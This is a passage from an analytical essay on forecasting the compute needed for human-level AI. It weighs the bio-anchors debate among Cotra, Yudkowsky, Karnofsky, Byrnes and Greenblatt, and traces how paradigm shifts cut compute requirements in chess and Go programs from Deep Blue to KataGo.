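The first figure allows for one halving and the second for three or four. The same discount comes to a factor of about 50 from 2006 to 2021, so 50 times the compute should have been enough to reproduce any 2021 result with methods from before deep learning. Yudkowsky clearly expects both tests to fail, but he ran neither. Later sections report the evidence on each.

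The GPT-2 test is less fair to Cotra than the Go test. Her definition of 2020 methods allowed for a few more years of engineering. By the same rule, the methods of early 2017 might include the transformer, which appeared that year, and in that case the GPT-2 test excludes a method her model allows. The Go result is harder to account for this way because it came ten years after the methods. She could count deep learning as a breakthrough, which her model covers with a separate 10% allowance. But then what actually happened would have fallen within a 2006 forecaster's 10%, for which the model gave no estimate of the compute required.

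Yudkowsky also suspected that the freedom to choose such rates had made it easy to reach a reasonable-sounding date. Cotra's median was 2050, and Yudkowsky cited a humorous law, which he credited to Charles Platt, that forecasts always put strong AI 30 years away. Karnofsky replied that past forecasts fit the law only loosely, and that "a few decades" had been a good answer for the last few decades anyway.

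A later exchange gives better evidence of how much freedom the model leaves its users. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), a discussion Yudkowsky started, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo recalled setting each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to the value he thought right and getting a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why, if the same method could produce 2030 or 2050, its users didn't admit that intuition came first. Kokotajlo said working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he found it hard to be sure of the cause. His date now looks much better than Cotra's, so the framework allows a good forecast, but it didn't help either of them tell which inputs were right.

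### Is the old estimate at least an upper bound?

Even if a new paradigm replaces the old one, the old estimate might still show how much compute would be enough. Yudkowsky has Open Philanthropy raise this point near the end of the dialogue, arguing that a calculation must be informative if it gives even a "soft upper bound", a figure that is probably but not certainly high enough.

Yudkowsky replies that the bound holds only if the design in the calculation can reach human-level intelligence at all. He thought it probably couldn't.

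Open Philanthropy's character then objects that Yudkowsky is inconsistent in saying both that the estimate isn't an upper bound and that it is predictably too high. If the old route would work with roughly the estimated compute, the estimate is an upper bound, and new methods can only make AGI arrive sooner. If the old route might fail, the true requirement could be higher, and Yudkowsky has no grounds for calling the estimate predictably too high. He admits that "there's some justice to that" and separates the two claims. He holds that the biological estimate, taken on its own terms, provides very little information about when AGI will arrive. Independently of the estimate, he expects AGI sooner than Cotra did. In the 2025 discussion he summed up his answer to her as "You don't know, I don't know", with a direction of error added only for people who insisted on one.

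Given this concession, the argument about paradigms is not by itself a reason to expect AGI early. Yudkowsky expects it early because 30 years is long enough for large changes in a field where so many people are looking for methods that need less compute. He thought that either deep learning would succeed well before 2050 or researchers would find something better. In his Astral Codex Ten retrospective, Scott Alexander thinks this reasoning held up and that the first possibility came true. The reasoning leaves out a third case, in which deep learning stalls and nobody finds a successor for decades. Yudkowsky had judged that unlikely, but his account of R does not rule it out.

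Karnofsky accepts more of this than the tone of his reply suggests. He didn't believe that the exact GPT design would produce transformative AI either. But he thought that something close to it was a strong contender, especially with decades to improve it, and that this was enough for a soft upper bound. He called a slightly modified version of the assumption "tentative and probably true," in response to Yudkowsky, who had called the original tentative and probably false. He added that somebody who expects AGI soon on unrelated grounds has no reason to change their mind because of Cotra's report. The disagreement about the bound is therefore about whether methods close to those of 2020 could produce transformative AI, which neither man could settle by argument.

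They also disagreed about how soon a new paradigm would take over. Karnofsky thought it odd to expect one confidently by 2040. Deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs in AI for nearly a decade, and neural networks had been a contender throughout the field's history. He suggested that paradigms may have changed more often before 2012 because the field was making less progress.

Evolution provides a bound that doesn't depend on the GPT design. Karnofsky argued that people can use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did, so 10^43 operations is relevant even if it is a poor median estimate. Adam Shimi, a commenter, objected that evolution and human researchers take different paths through the space of possible designs, and that nothing can be inferred about the length of one path from the other unless somebody shows how they are connected. Karnofsky answered that this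 difference doesn't refute the guess that human researchers will need no more computation than evolution did.

Karnofsky has the stronger argument about upper bounds, and Shimi agreed that simulating all of evolution in enough detail would produce AGI. But Shimi also noted that nobody knows how much detail is enough. Counting only the operations inside brains leaves out the bodies and environments that did the selecting, so the true bound could be far above 10^43 FLOP. Even if the bound is 10^43, a forecaster can't use it to tell whether the next method will need 10^26 or 10^36 FLOP.

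Vanessa Kosoy raised another difficulty in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. Mark Xu had defended the idea that each new algorithm takes over where an older one stops improving, and proposed converting FLOP spent with any future algorithm into an equivalent number of 2020 FLOP, at a rate that rises predictably over time. Kosoy asked what the unit means if the 2020 algorithms have already levelled off. Kokotajlo replied that 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough with 2020 algorithms, which gives the unit a meaning only for people who share his judgement. Xu said the main trouble was estimating the original requirement, and that this estimate could go wrong in the same way as a 1950 estimate in watts.

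Carl Shulman made the strongest case in those comments for relying on compute. Over the history of AI, compute has grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few. More compute also helps researchers find better methods, because they can run more experiments and because some methods work well only at large scale. If so, K and H in Yudkowsky's account are not independent, and a graph of hardware gives some information about knowledge. Kosoy answered that a constant number of researchers still adds to knowledge every year, so slow growth in their number doesn't mean that knowledge contributes little. Shulman's point supports using compute as a rough guide to the pace of progress, but it doesn't show how much compute a method that nobody has invented would need.

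### The forecast that GPT would level off

Yudkowsky, who doubted the upper bound, mostly expected the exact GPT design to stop improving "not very far beyond the GPT-3 level" if developers enlarged it to Cotra's brain-sized scale and trained it with the techniques of the day. He wrote in 2021 that it might perform as well as GPT-4 would, but not much better. In December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, he again guessed that scaling it up would not be enough for AGI.

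Progress did not level off there. In February 2026 Alexander wrote that scaling laws had mostly held and that AI systems were progressing through tasks that take people hours and approaching those that take a full day. By late 2026 the leading models, still descended from the GPT design, often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Yudkowsky's forecast of where that line of models would stall was wrong, and Karnofsky's bet on something not far from GPT looks much better.

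Read literally, the forecast remains untested, because it concerned an unmodified GPT with about 3 × 10^14 parameters and developers have since added mixture-of-experts layers and reasoning training. In 2021, Yudkowsky mentioned mixture-of-experts as something he didn't particularly expect to succeed. He counted it as part of deep learning, but said that even such a small shift would undo Cotra's calculation if it saved more than a factor of two in compute over two years. Most published estimates of its gain are well above that threshold. Small shifts may therefore be enough to make a compute estimate wrong, even without the dramatic shifts that his historical examples suggest.

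*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) argues that reasoning models were the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. The essay cites estimates of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for training GPT-4 and 5 × 10^25 for GPT-5, whereas the earlier pattern of a hundredfold increase per generation implied at least 10^27 for GPT-5. It acknowledges that the change doesn't feel quite like the move from recurrent networks to transformers. A commenter replied that longer thinking soon costs more than hiring a person, so it gave a boost worth about two years of progress without changing the longer trend.

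The GPT-5 comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI chooses its model numbers and they don't correspond to fixed levels of performance. GPT-5 used a twentieth of the training compute that the old pattern implied, but this doesn't mean the compute requirement fell twentyfold. To measure that fall, we would need to know how much compute it would take to match GPT-5 with pretraining alone.

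## The view that the next paradigm will need far less compute

Yudkowsky argued that nobody can calculate how much compute an uninvented method will need. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, agrees that today's scaling curves are no guide to the next paradigm. Still, in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he guesses that about one consumer graphics card will be enough to train human-level AI from scratch, and also to run it at human speed. He estimates that training will take a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. He uses GPT-4, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, as his reference point, so the requirement is about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, which is within the range below 10^23 that Cotra had ruled out.

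The factor of 1,000 isn't a compute-equivalent gain, because it compares systems of different ability. GPT-4 fell well short of human level, so the reduction in compute at a fixed level of performance would have to be larger. Byrnes thinks language models will never reach human level, in which case the gain would be undefined.

### What the brain computes

Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He describes it as about 100 million repeating units that start with random settings and learn by roughly the same procedure everywhere. Neuroscientists disagree about this procedure, and simulations based on their theories have no practical use so far. Yet people used the same brain design to invent farming, science and rockets, which have little to do with life on the savannah. So at least one general learning algorithm exists that nobody has managed to write down.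 Byrnes expects its core to be fairly simple, because the instructions for building a brain must fit in the genome.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes estimates how much computing the brain's algorithm does by counting the signals that cross synapses, the connections between neurons. He starts from a report by Joe Carlsmith, whose figures imply 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second, and prefers the lower part of this range. He assumes 10^14 synapses, up to one signal per second at each, and one FLOP per signal, which gives at most 10^14 FLOP per second. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card at the time, performs about 8 × 10^13. Byrnes gives a 75% probability that a PC with this card could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed, once researchers had spent about three years making the algorithm efficient.

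Byrnes thinks the true figure is probably lower than the brain estimate, because engineers who understand an algorithm don't have to simulate the neurons that carry it out. One of his examples is the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console. In 2011, a programmer struggled to reproduce its behaviour exactly on a PC with 1,000 times its clock speed, but rougher imitations had played the same games on 1990s PCs with less than a hundredth of that PC's clock speed. Byrnes therefore divides the brain estimate by perhaps 100, though he says he isn't justifying that particular number. Yudkowsky goes further, guessing that people could eventually work out how to run AGI on a home computer from 1995.

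### One lifetime of learning

People learn as they live, so a brain's training compute is its speed multiplied by the time it takes to grow up:

training FLOP = FLOP per second × seconds of learning

As Byrnes explains in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021), Cotra's lifetime estimate starts by multiplying 10^15 FLOP per second by about 30 years, or 10^9 seconds. That gives 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute. She then multiplied by about 1,000, partly because human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones, and gave less weight to low values. Byrnes's inputs give a much smaller total. He estimates that raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the compute of one year of adult work.

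| Calculation | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Cotra: 10^15 FLOP per second for 30 years, times 1,000 | 10^27 |
| The same without the factor of 1,000 | 10^24 |
| Byrnes: 10^14 FLOP per second for 20 years | 6 × 10^22 |
| A thousandth of GPT-4's training compute | 2 × 10^22 |
| Ten H100 chips for two weeks | 10^22 |

The last row is roughly what Byrnes expects researchers to use in practice. At 8 × 10^13 FLOP per second, the single gaming card would need more than seven years to perform 2 × 10^22 FLOP, whereas Byrnes says many months. That discrepancy is small compared with the uncertainty about the brain, since Carlsmith's range gives anything from 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP over 30 years. Even the top of that range is below the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that went into Grok 4. If a lifetime of brain activity is the right thing to count, developers already have enough compute and lack only the algorithm.

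Most of the gap between Cotra and Byrnes comes from her factor of 1,000. Byrnes considers it double counting, because converting synapses into FLOP already accounts for the compute needed to do the brain's work on a chip. He argues that a faithful simulation would have a factor of exactly 1, and that a direct implementation should have a lower one. For example, a programmer could use one line of code for a sine wave to replace some circuits of about 30 neurons that only produce a steady rhythm. He also rejects Cotra's argument that some company would already have trained a system that needs so little compute, because companies can't run an algorithm that hasn't been discovered.

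He is right about a researcher who knows how the brain learns. But Cotra was estimating what people could do with the methods of 2020, and a large penalty is reasonable for people using those methods. Her factor of 1,000 therefore mostly reflects the fact that researchers didn't know the brain's algorithm, and the question is how quickly they will learn it.

### What evolution supplied

A newborn's brain isn't blank, so counting only one lifetime may leave out most of the work. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), a reply to Byrnes and others, supports this objection with a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues. They had people play a simple platform game and disguised its objects so that players couldn't recognise things like ladders or enemies by sight. Masking the main object cues together raised the time people took to finish from under 2 minutes to over 20.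 Hiding what objects were and what they were for made little difference to a learning program, which had never relied on such knowledge.

The experiment shows that people learn new games quickly because they already know a lot, but it can't show how much of that knowledge is inherited. People have to learn that keys open doors, for example, and the lifetime calculation already includes what they learn in childhood.

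Byrnes answers the objection by arguing that evolution can't have supplied much more information than the genome can hold. He thinks a small team could find the remaining details, such as how to connect the parts of the network, by trial and error. But the size of the genome limits only how much information evolution passed on, not how much searching it took to find that information, just as a safe can have a short combination that takes years to guess. If researchers had to repeat even a trillionth of Cotra's 10^41 FLOP for evolution, they would need 10^29 FLOP, far more than any estimate of the compute used in a human lifetime. If they reach the design by understanding instead, they need years of work but few FLOP. Byrnes's figure is thus the compute required by a known method, and excludes any compute used to discover it.

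The essay also argues that learning from less data may take more compute. A 12-year-old has heard about 100 million words, while leading language models train on tens of trillions of tokens. Developers could narrow this gap with larger networks or by letting a system practise on imagined experience, but both use more compute for each piece of real experience. Byrnes replied that his estimate rests mainly on how much the brain computes, and only a little on how few examples it needs. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on Gwern.net, proposes reducing both data and compute by training extremely large networks on small, carefully chosen datasets, with unusually large adjustments at each step. This is still only a proposal. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026), doubts that developers have made much progress on learning from less data, and attributes most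 recent gains to more and better data.

### Finding the algorithm and running it

Brains prove that an efficient algorithm is possible, but not that anyone is close to finding one. Byrnes says finding one will probably take 5 to 25 years, though he adds that nobody really knows. He expects at most two years to pass between a system that seems irrelevant and one that far surpasses people.

People often object that if a much better paradigm existed, somebody would have found it by now. Byrnes answered in 2025 with the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still open despite a million-dollar prize. He doubted that even billions of dollars would necessarily have produced a proof. A proof found with AI settled the conjecture in November 2026. His example still shows that talented people can fail to solve a valuable problem for more than a century. But he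 had chosen it as a problem that money hadn't solved, and AI that companies had spent billions on then helped to solve it. He had also predicted that language models would contribute to the search for a new paradigm only as ordinary research tools, much like programming libraries. That is harder to believe now, and if AI can speed up the search, the new paradigm could arrive sooner than he expected.

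As compute gets cheaper, more people can afford to search for a new paradigm. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimated that 3 × 10^23 FLOP, perhaps the computation a human brain does in a lifetime, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost about $30,000 five years later. The Transformer news article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that some researchers are already betting billions on alternatives to language models. These include world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change, and pure reinforcement learning. However, a successful alternative might still need a lot of compute, and it might not work like a brain. Very small networks that solve reasoning puzzles need little compute, but they handle only a narrow kind of task.

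Even a known algorithm might run badly on existing chips. Graphics cards reach full speed when they multiply large, densely filled grids of numbers, but most pairs of neurons in the brain are not connected. In the comments on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, one reader argued that most of a card's operations would therefore be wasted on zeros, and that matching the brain this way would take about 10^17 FLOP per second. Twenty years at that speed comes to 6 × 10^25 FLOP, or three times GPT-4's training compute, so there would be no reduction in compute. The same reader thought that moving data from memory would be an even tighter limit, and that one brain-sized model would need about 100 RTX 4090s.

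Byrnes replies that the chip needs to store only what the brain knows, which takes far less space than a copy of every synapse. He first put this at no more than 10 gigabytes, then raised the limit to 100 after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, a man said to have memorised 9,000 books. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so a system at the new limit would not fit on one card, but Byrnes kept his estimate of 75%. Needing more memory damages his view less than needing more arithmetic would. Even if the system needed a hundred cards, which would rule out a single gaming PC, that would be a tiny cluster by the standards of language models, and the training FLOP could stay the same. The argument about zeros matters more. Its strength depends on whether the algorithm still works without a synapse-by-synapse copy, which nobody can check until the algorithm is found.

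### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, accepts that a new paradigm might eventually run on very little compute, but argues in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1* that researchers will first build weaker and less efficient versions. He imagines a system that needs 1,000 times the compute of a human lifetime to match top experts. If a lifetime is 10^24 FLOP, this comes to 10^27 FLOP, about twice Grok 4's training compute. With Byrnes's lower figure for a lifetime, it comes to 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which the largest developers already have enough compute for. Greenblatt therefore expects somebody to automate large parts of AI research on a big cluster more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU.

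Greenblatt also expects developers to combine early versions with language models, or to train them on human text, so that performance rises more gradually. Byrnes thinks imitation would get in the way, because a language model learns to repeat a puzzling remark instead of asking what it means, as a person would. Another commenter supported Greenblatt, arguing that evolution works in small steps that each have to be useful, so even a partial version of the brain's algorithm should have some value. Byrnes answered that a partial version would attract little notice as long as language models did better. His claim concerns only what happens after the new method overtakes them.

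That answer supports his case for a sudden jump in ability, but it doesn't show that the first version to overtake language models will need little compute. Byrnes expects researchers to make the algorithm efficient early on, because nobody wants to wait a year for a training run that a few months of engineering could shorten. A company with a large cluster has less reason to do this, because it can run a wasteful version quickly. Byrnes himself wrote in his 2023 post that his estimate was most likely to be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more if researchers missed some principle that the brain uses and made up for it with scale.

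The two also read the history of algorithms differently. Greenblatt expects it to take a long time to get from a wasteful version of a method to an efficient one. Byrnes thinks researchers usually quickly get close to a method's limits, and argued in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that language models are evidence for this.

### The premise about language models

Byrnes said in 2025 that language models would never scale to superintelligence, even with reinforcement learning, images and software tools added. His main reason was that they get nearly all their ability from imitating human text, which limits them to what people already know. He admitted that he could be wrong and expected to find out fairly soon. One of his tests for general intelligence is whether an AI can found a company and build it up to a billion dollars in yearly revenue with no human help.

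The events of 2026 are evidence against that ceiling, since a proof of the Riemann hypothesis was not something people already knew. In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026), Byrnes argued that the models' abilities still come mainly from pretraining. A reader asked what follows from this, since reinforcement learning can reshape what pretraining supplies. Mathematics and programming also have answers that a computer can check, which running a company mostly doesn't. The premise could still be true, but the reason Byrnes gave for it is weaker than it was in 2025.

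His compute estimate doesn't depend on the premise. Even if a language model reached human level with 10^28 FLOP of training, a brain-like algorithm might do the same with 10^22. In that case, the more efficient method would arrive second, perhaps because the first AI discovered it, and an estimate based on language models would have given the right date for human-level AI.

### Where the three views part

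Cotra, Yudkowsky and Byrnes disagree about four things that past changes of method can help to settle.

- How much compute a new paradigm saves at a fixed level of performance. A thousandfold saving takes 26 years at Cotra's rate and about six at the measured one. Byrnes expects at least that much from one discovery. Yudkowsky also expects large savings but denies that anyone can calculate them beforehand.
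- Whether the saving depends on scale. A steady discount assumes that it doesn't, whereas Byrnes expects the whole relation between compute and performance to change.
- Whether new methods build on old compute. Greenblatt and Alexander expect the next paradigm to use the data centres that companies built for language models. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander adds that leading companies won't risk a new approach while the old one still improves with scale. Byrnes expects the breakthrough to come from researchers with small experimental models, who could then train a powerful system from scratch on hardware that tens of thousands of groups can afford.
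- What a compute threshold bounds. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether it is an upper bound at all. If Byrnes is right, a threshold based on language models could be a valid upper bound and still be useless as a warning, because the first superintelligence might need less than a thousandth of it.

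## Chess and Go under search, handcrafted evaluation and self-play

Board games are convenient for comparing compute requirements across paradigms, because programs from different periods can play each other. Elo ratings put the results on one scale. A player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 76% of the available points, and a player rated 400 points above, about 91%. Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion in 1997, had a rating of about 2,850.

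### Search with a handcrafted evaluation

A traditional chess program searches possible moves, the replies to them, and so on to some depth. It then scores the resulting positions and works backward, assuming that each side will choose its best move. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, describes the main shortcut, alpha-beta pruning. Once the program finds a reply that refutes a move, it can ignore the other replies to that move. If it examines good moves first, it can search about twice as deep for the same work. Hsu estimates that pruning reduces the work by up to 40 billion-fold for a search the size of Deep Blue's. The reduction is far smaller in a shallow search, so alpha-beta pruning is an extreme case of a scale-dependent improvement.

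Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov, had 30 ordinary processors and 480 chips built only for chess. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu report in *Deep Blue* (2001) that each chip searched 2 to 2.5 million positions per second, and that the machine averaged 126 million per second on its longer searches in the match. It scored positions with a formula of over 8,000 features, such as king safety and pawn structure. The team set and adjusted the weights with a grandmaster's help, and there was no training phase in the modern sense. Hsu estimates that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what a chip did for one position. Three minutes of search therefore took the equivalent of about 10^15 operations. These were mostly not floating-point operations, but they are the closest thing to a FLOP count for this kind of program.

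An earlier version of Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996. The team then more than doubled the number of chips, but spent most of its time on the evaluation because it had decided that the search was good enough. It is therefore unclear how much of the 1997 win came from the extra compute.

### New programs on old computers

*Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), by an author who posts as hippke, tests how much compute later chess software could have saved. Stockfish 8, a 2016 program with a handcrafted evaluation, played against versions of itself that were limited to searching fewer positions, to simulate slower processors. It played at Kasparov's level with 68 million instructions per second, about the speed of a 486 personal computer from 1994.

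In three minutes, that computer would carry out about 10^10 instructions, or roughly a 75,000th of the figure for Deep Blue. hippke estimates a saving of only two to three orders of magnitude over the best PC programs of the time. The size of a compute-equivalent gain therefore depends heavily on the reference algorithm. Deep Blue's designers used special hardware to make up for a wasteful search. For example, they left out null-move pruning because early research hadn't convinced them that it worked. With this technique, a program stops examining a line if one side would be doing well even after skipping a turn. Stockfish uses it, along with many other ways to avoid searching unpromising moves.

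The compute needed to play at Kasparov's level fell at least a hundredfold without a paradigm shift, through refinements to a single method. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes Deep Blue and Stockfish 8 as having very similar designs.

The exact date is uncertain. A year later, in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, hippke measured processors by how many positions they could search and concluded that Stockfish 8 would have reached Kasparov's level on a good home computer of 1997. Ordinary PC programs reached that level around 2006. The post's benchmarks could support an earlier date than 1997, since a Pentium from 1995 could search about 140,000 positions in the 22.5 seconds allowed per move, more than Stockfish 8 needed to match Kasparov. But hippke warns that the match between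 speeds and years may be off by a factor of a few, and the program's ratings come from games against other programs, not people.

### Old programs on new computers

Testing an old engine on new hardware is harder. For *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), hippke ran Rebel 6, an old commercial program, against a recent Stockfish on a modern computer. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, so the gap was too wide to measure. hippke then compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much compute to play equally well. Affordable processors had become only about eight times as fast in those years, enough to close 30% to 50% of the rating gap.

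A 32-fold saving in eight years means that the requirement halved about every 19 months, close to the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found for image recognition. The method also changed during those years, when the developers replaced the handcrafted evaluation with a small neural network. But hippke tested only games of 30 seconds or less, and the ratio might differ at normal speeds.

The two tests, which gave 100 to 1,000 in one direction and 32 in the other, used different programs and covered different spans of time. Even with the same pair of programs, the direction would matter, because chess programs gain less and less from extra search. When hippke halved Stockfish 8's search from 17.5 million positions per move, the program lost 14 rating points, compared with 335 when the search was halved from 8,500.

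If a new program were 200 points stronger than Stockfish 8 at every amount of compute, the compute it saved would depend on the level of play at which the two were compared. With a small search, Stockfish 8 can gain 200 points by doubling from about 8,500 positions to 17,000, so the new program saves a factor of 2. With a larger search, Stockfish 8 needed a 32-fold increase, from 546,000 positions to 17.5 million, to gain about the same amount. Running old software on a new computer therefore gives a larger ratio than running new software on an old computer, because it measures the saving at the new program's higher level, where extra search adds less strength. The old program may even stop improving before it reaches that level.

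Progress in the rating lists looks much smoother than any of these ratios. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examined the rating of the best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list in each year from 1984 to 2018 and found that it rose in roughly a straight line. The largest jump, in 2008, equaled four years of normal progress and came when the association introduced both faster computers and a stronger program. A forecaster could have extended that line successfully without knowing how much of the progress came from hardware.

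### Go from random games to AlphaGo

In Go, a player usually has many more legal moves than in chess, and nobody managed to write a reliable formula for who is winning. Programs built on handcrafted rules remained far below professional level. In 2006, programmers turned to Monte Carlo tree search, which needs no such formula. The program repeats four steps thousands of times:

1. It follows a line of moves that has done well so far or that it has rarely tried.
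2. It adds a new position at the end of that line.
3. From there, it plays the game out with random or nearly random moves.
4. It records the winner for every position along the line.

The program then plays the move it has explored most. The average result of many random games is informative about a position, though a single game is poor evidence, and the search concentrates on the moves that look best. One such program, MoGo, soon reached master level on a small 9 × 9 board, but the full 19 × 19 board was much harder. According to course notes from the University of Alberta, top professionals were still beating the top programs just before AlphaGo, even when the program started with three extra stones.

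AlphaGo kept the tree search but guided it with two neural networks. A policy network suggested promising moves, and a value network estimated who would win. DeepMind trained them first on games between human experts and then on games the program played against itself. Without search, the networks played about as well as tree-search programs that simulated thousands of random games per move. With search, AlphaGo won 99.8% of its games against other programs. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in formal games in 2015 and Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. In May 2017 a later version, AlphaGo Master, beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0. *Learning to Play* (2026) reports that Master ran on a machine with only four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks.

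Master still learned partly from human games, but AlphaGo Zero, published later in 2017, started with random moves and learned only by playing itself. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) gives AlphaGo Zero a rating of 5,135, compared with 3,800 for Shin Jinseo, the strongest human player. The method therefore didn't need human knowledge of the game, which a forecaster might have considered the scarcest input.

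### Could the methods of 2006 have reached professional level?

Yudkowsky's test was whether the methods of 2006 could play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute. Nobody has run this experiment, but ratings allow a rough estimate. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* finds that Go programs gained an average of 246 rating points with each tenfold increase in computing power, or about 74 per doubling. At that rate, 8 to 16 times as much compute, which is three or four doublings, would add about 220 to 300 points.

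The gap was much larger than that. A winning rate of 99.8% puts AlphaGo about 1,080 points above the other programs of 2015. Fan Hui won two of his ten games against AlphaGo, counting informal ones, which puts him about 240 points below it and some 800 above the other programs. At 74 points per doubling, those programs would have needed about 11 doublings, or roughly 2,000 times as much compute, to reach even his level, which was well short of Lee Sedol's.

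The main counterargument is that these programs ran on much less hardware than AlphaGo. If they used a hundredth of its compute, giving them the same amount would add nearly 500 points, and a further 8 to 16 times as much would almost close the gap to Fan Hui. The test would also be easier to pass if "AlphaGo's compute" included its training, because a tree-search program needs no training and could use all of that compute to choose moves in a single match.

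But the estimate is generous in other ways. The programs of 2015 had nine years of improvements that a 2006 program lacked. The best Go programs gained 84 points per year on average, or about 750 over those nine years, and an unknown part of this came from better methods. The figure of 74 points per doubling is also too high for extra hardware alone, because programs running on faster computers usually had better algorithms. Differences in computing power explain only 49% of the variation in strength. And if Go programs behave like chess programs, each doubling helps less than the last.

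The 2006 methods would most likely have fallen short by a few hundred points, although the uncertainty is about as large as the shortfall. Gaining another 300 points would take four more doublings of compute even at the generous rate, which raises the requirement to at least 130 to 260 times AlphaGo's compute. This supports Yudkowsky's expectation that the test would fail, but not the stronger claim that the old method would have failed with any amount of compute, since Monte Carlo tree search approaches perfect play given unlimited time. AlphaGo also used tree search, so the new paradigm contained much of the old one.

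### What self-play cost

Silver and colleagues then applied a general version of AlphaGo Zero, called AlphaZero, to chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Its network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. The tree search uses these numbers instead of the random games that the older programs used. AlphaZero plays both sides of a game, searching before each move. Training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its estimates to the actual results. The improved network makes the next search better, and the cycle repeats.

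For chess, DeepMind ran this loop for nine hours, with 5,000 TPUs generating 44 million games. Each move took 800 simulations and 40 milliseconds. At that pace, the chips would have made about 4 billion moves, or a plausible 92 per game. AlphaZero's network had about 24 million weights in its main layers and applied them to each of the 64 squares, so evaluating one position took about 3 × 10^9 FLOP. The run therefore took about 10^22 FLOP. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish 8 after four hours, or about 4 × 10^21 FLOP.

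A Go board has 361 points, so each evaluation takes more compute. The same method gives about 4 × 10^22 FLOP for the 34-hour Go run. After eight hours of training, at about 10^22 FLOP, AlphaZero surpassed the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol.

In a 100-game chess match against Stockfish 8, with one minute per move, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the rest. It searched only 80,000 positions per second, while Stockfish searched 70 million. Silver and colleagues call this a more "human-like" approach to search because the network concentrates on a few promising lines. But in hippke's tests, a 2.2 GHz processor needed only about 3,000 clock cycles for each position Stockfish 8 searched, about a millionth of the arithmetic AlphaZero's network does per position. AlphaZero therefore did roughly a thousand times as much arithmetic per move as Stockfish, even though it searched about a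 thousandth as many positions.

Stockfish might have caught up with AlphaZero by using the same amount of arithmetic. AlphaZero's match score corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. At 14 points per doubling, Stockfish would have needed about 140 times as much search to close that gap, which would still be less arithmetic than AlphaZero used. But Stockfish was already searching far more than the 17.5 million positions at which hippke measured those 14 points, so the gain per doubling had probably shrunk further. Silver and colleagues also found that AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did.

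The neural approach does worse at the other end of the scale. hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, needs about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach 3,000 points on a 1990s Pentium. Larger networks might not run on such a computer. A forecaster who compared the two methods on 1990s hardware would have concluded that neural networks were a poor way to play chess.

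### KataGo and savings after the shift

The first version of a new paradigm can use far more compute than necessary. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaZero for Go, took about 74 GPU-years to train on Nvidia V100 chips. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes a stronger program, KataGo, that took about 1.4 GPU-years to train, roughly 50 times less. If the chips ran at a typical fraction of their peak speed, 1.4 GPU-years is roughly 1 to 2 × 10^21 FLOP.

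KataGo still learned entirely from games against itself. Wu's changes mostly got more information out of each game. AlphaZero's network learns only who won, while KataGo's also learns to predict which player will end up owning each point on the board. If its prediction is wrong in one corner, training can correct that part directly. KataGo also searched deeply on only a quarter of the moves and quickly on the rest, so it finished more games with the same compute.

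Wu measured the value of each technique by training without it for two days. The four techniques that could apply to other games together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.6, and the two that relied on features of Go cut it by another factor of 2.6, for a total of about 9. Wu suspects this is too low, because several of the techniques became more useful as training went on. Some of the remaining difference from ELF probably came from engineering. The savings may not carry over to other games. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) points out that finishing more long games of Go requires a different use of compute from examining more chess positions.

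KataGo's better method reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of play, but its developers later used more compute to get a stronger program. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), KataGo overtook ELF after 513 GPU-days of training, while its later networks had more than 15,000 GPU-days, almost 30 times as much compute.

### Neural networks with less search

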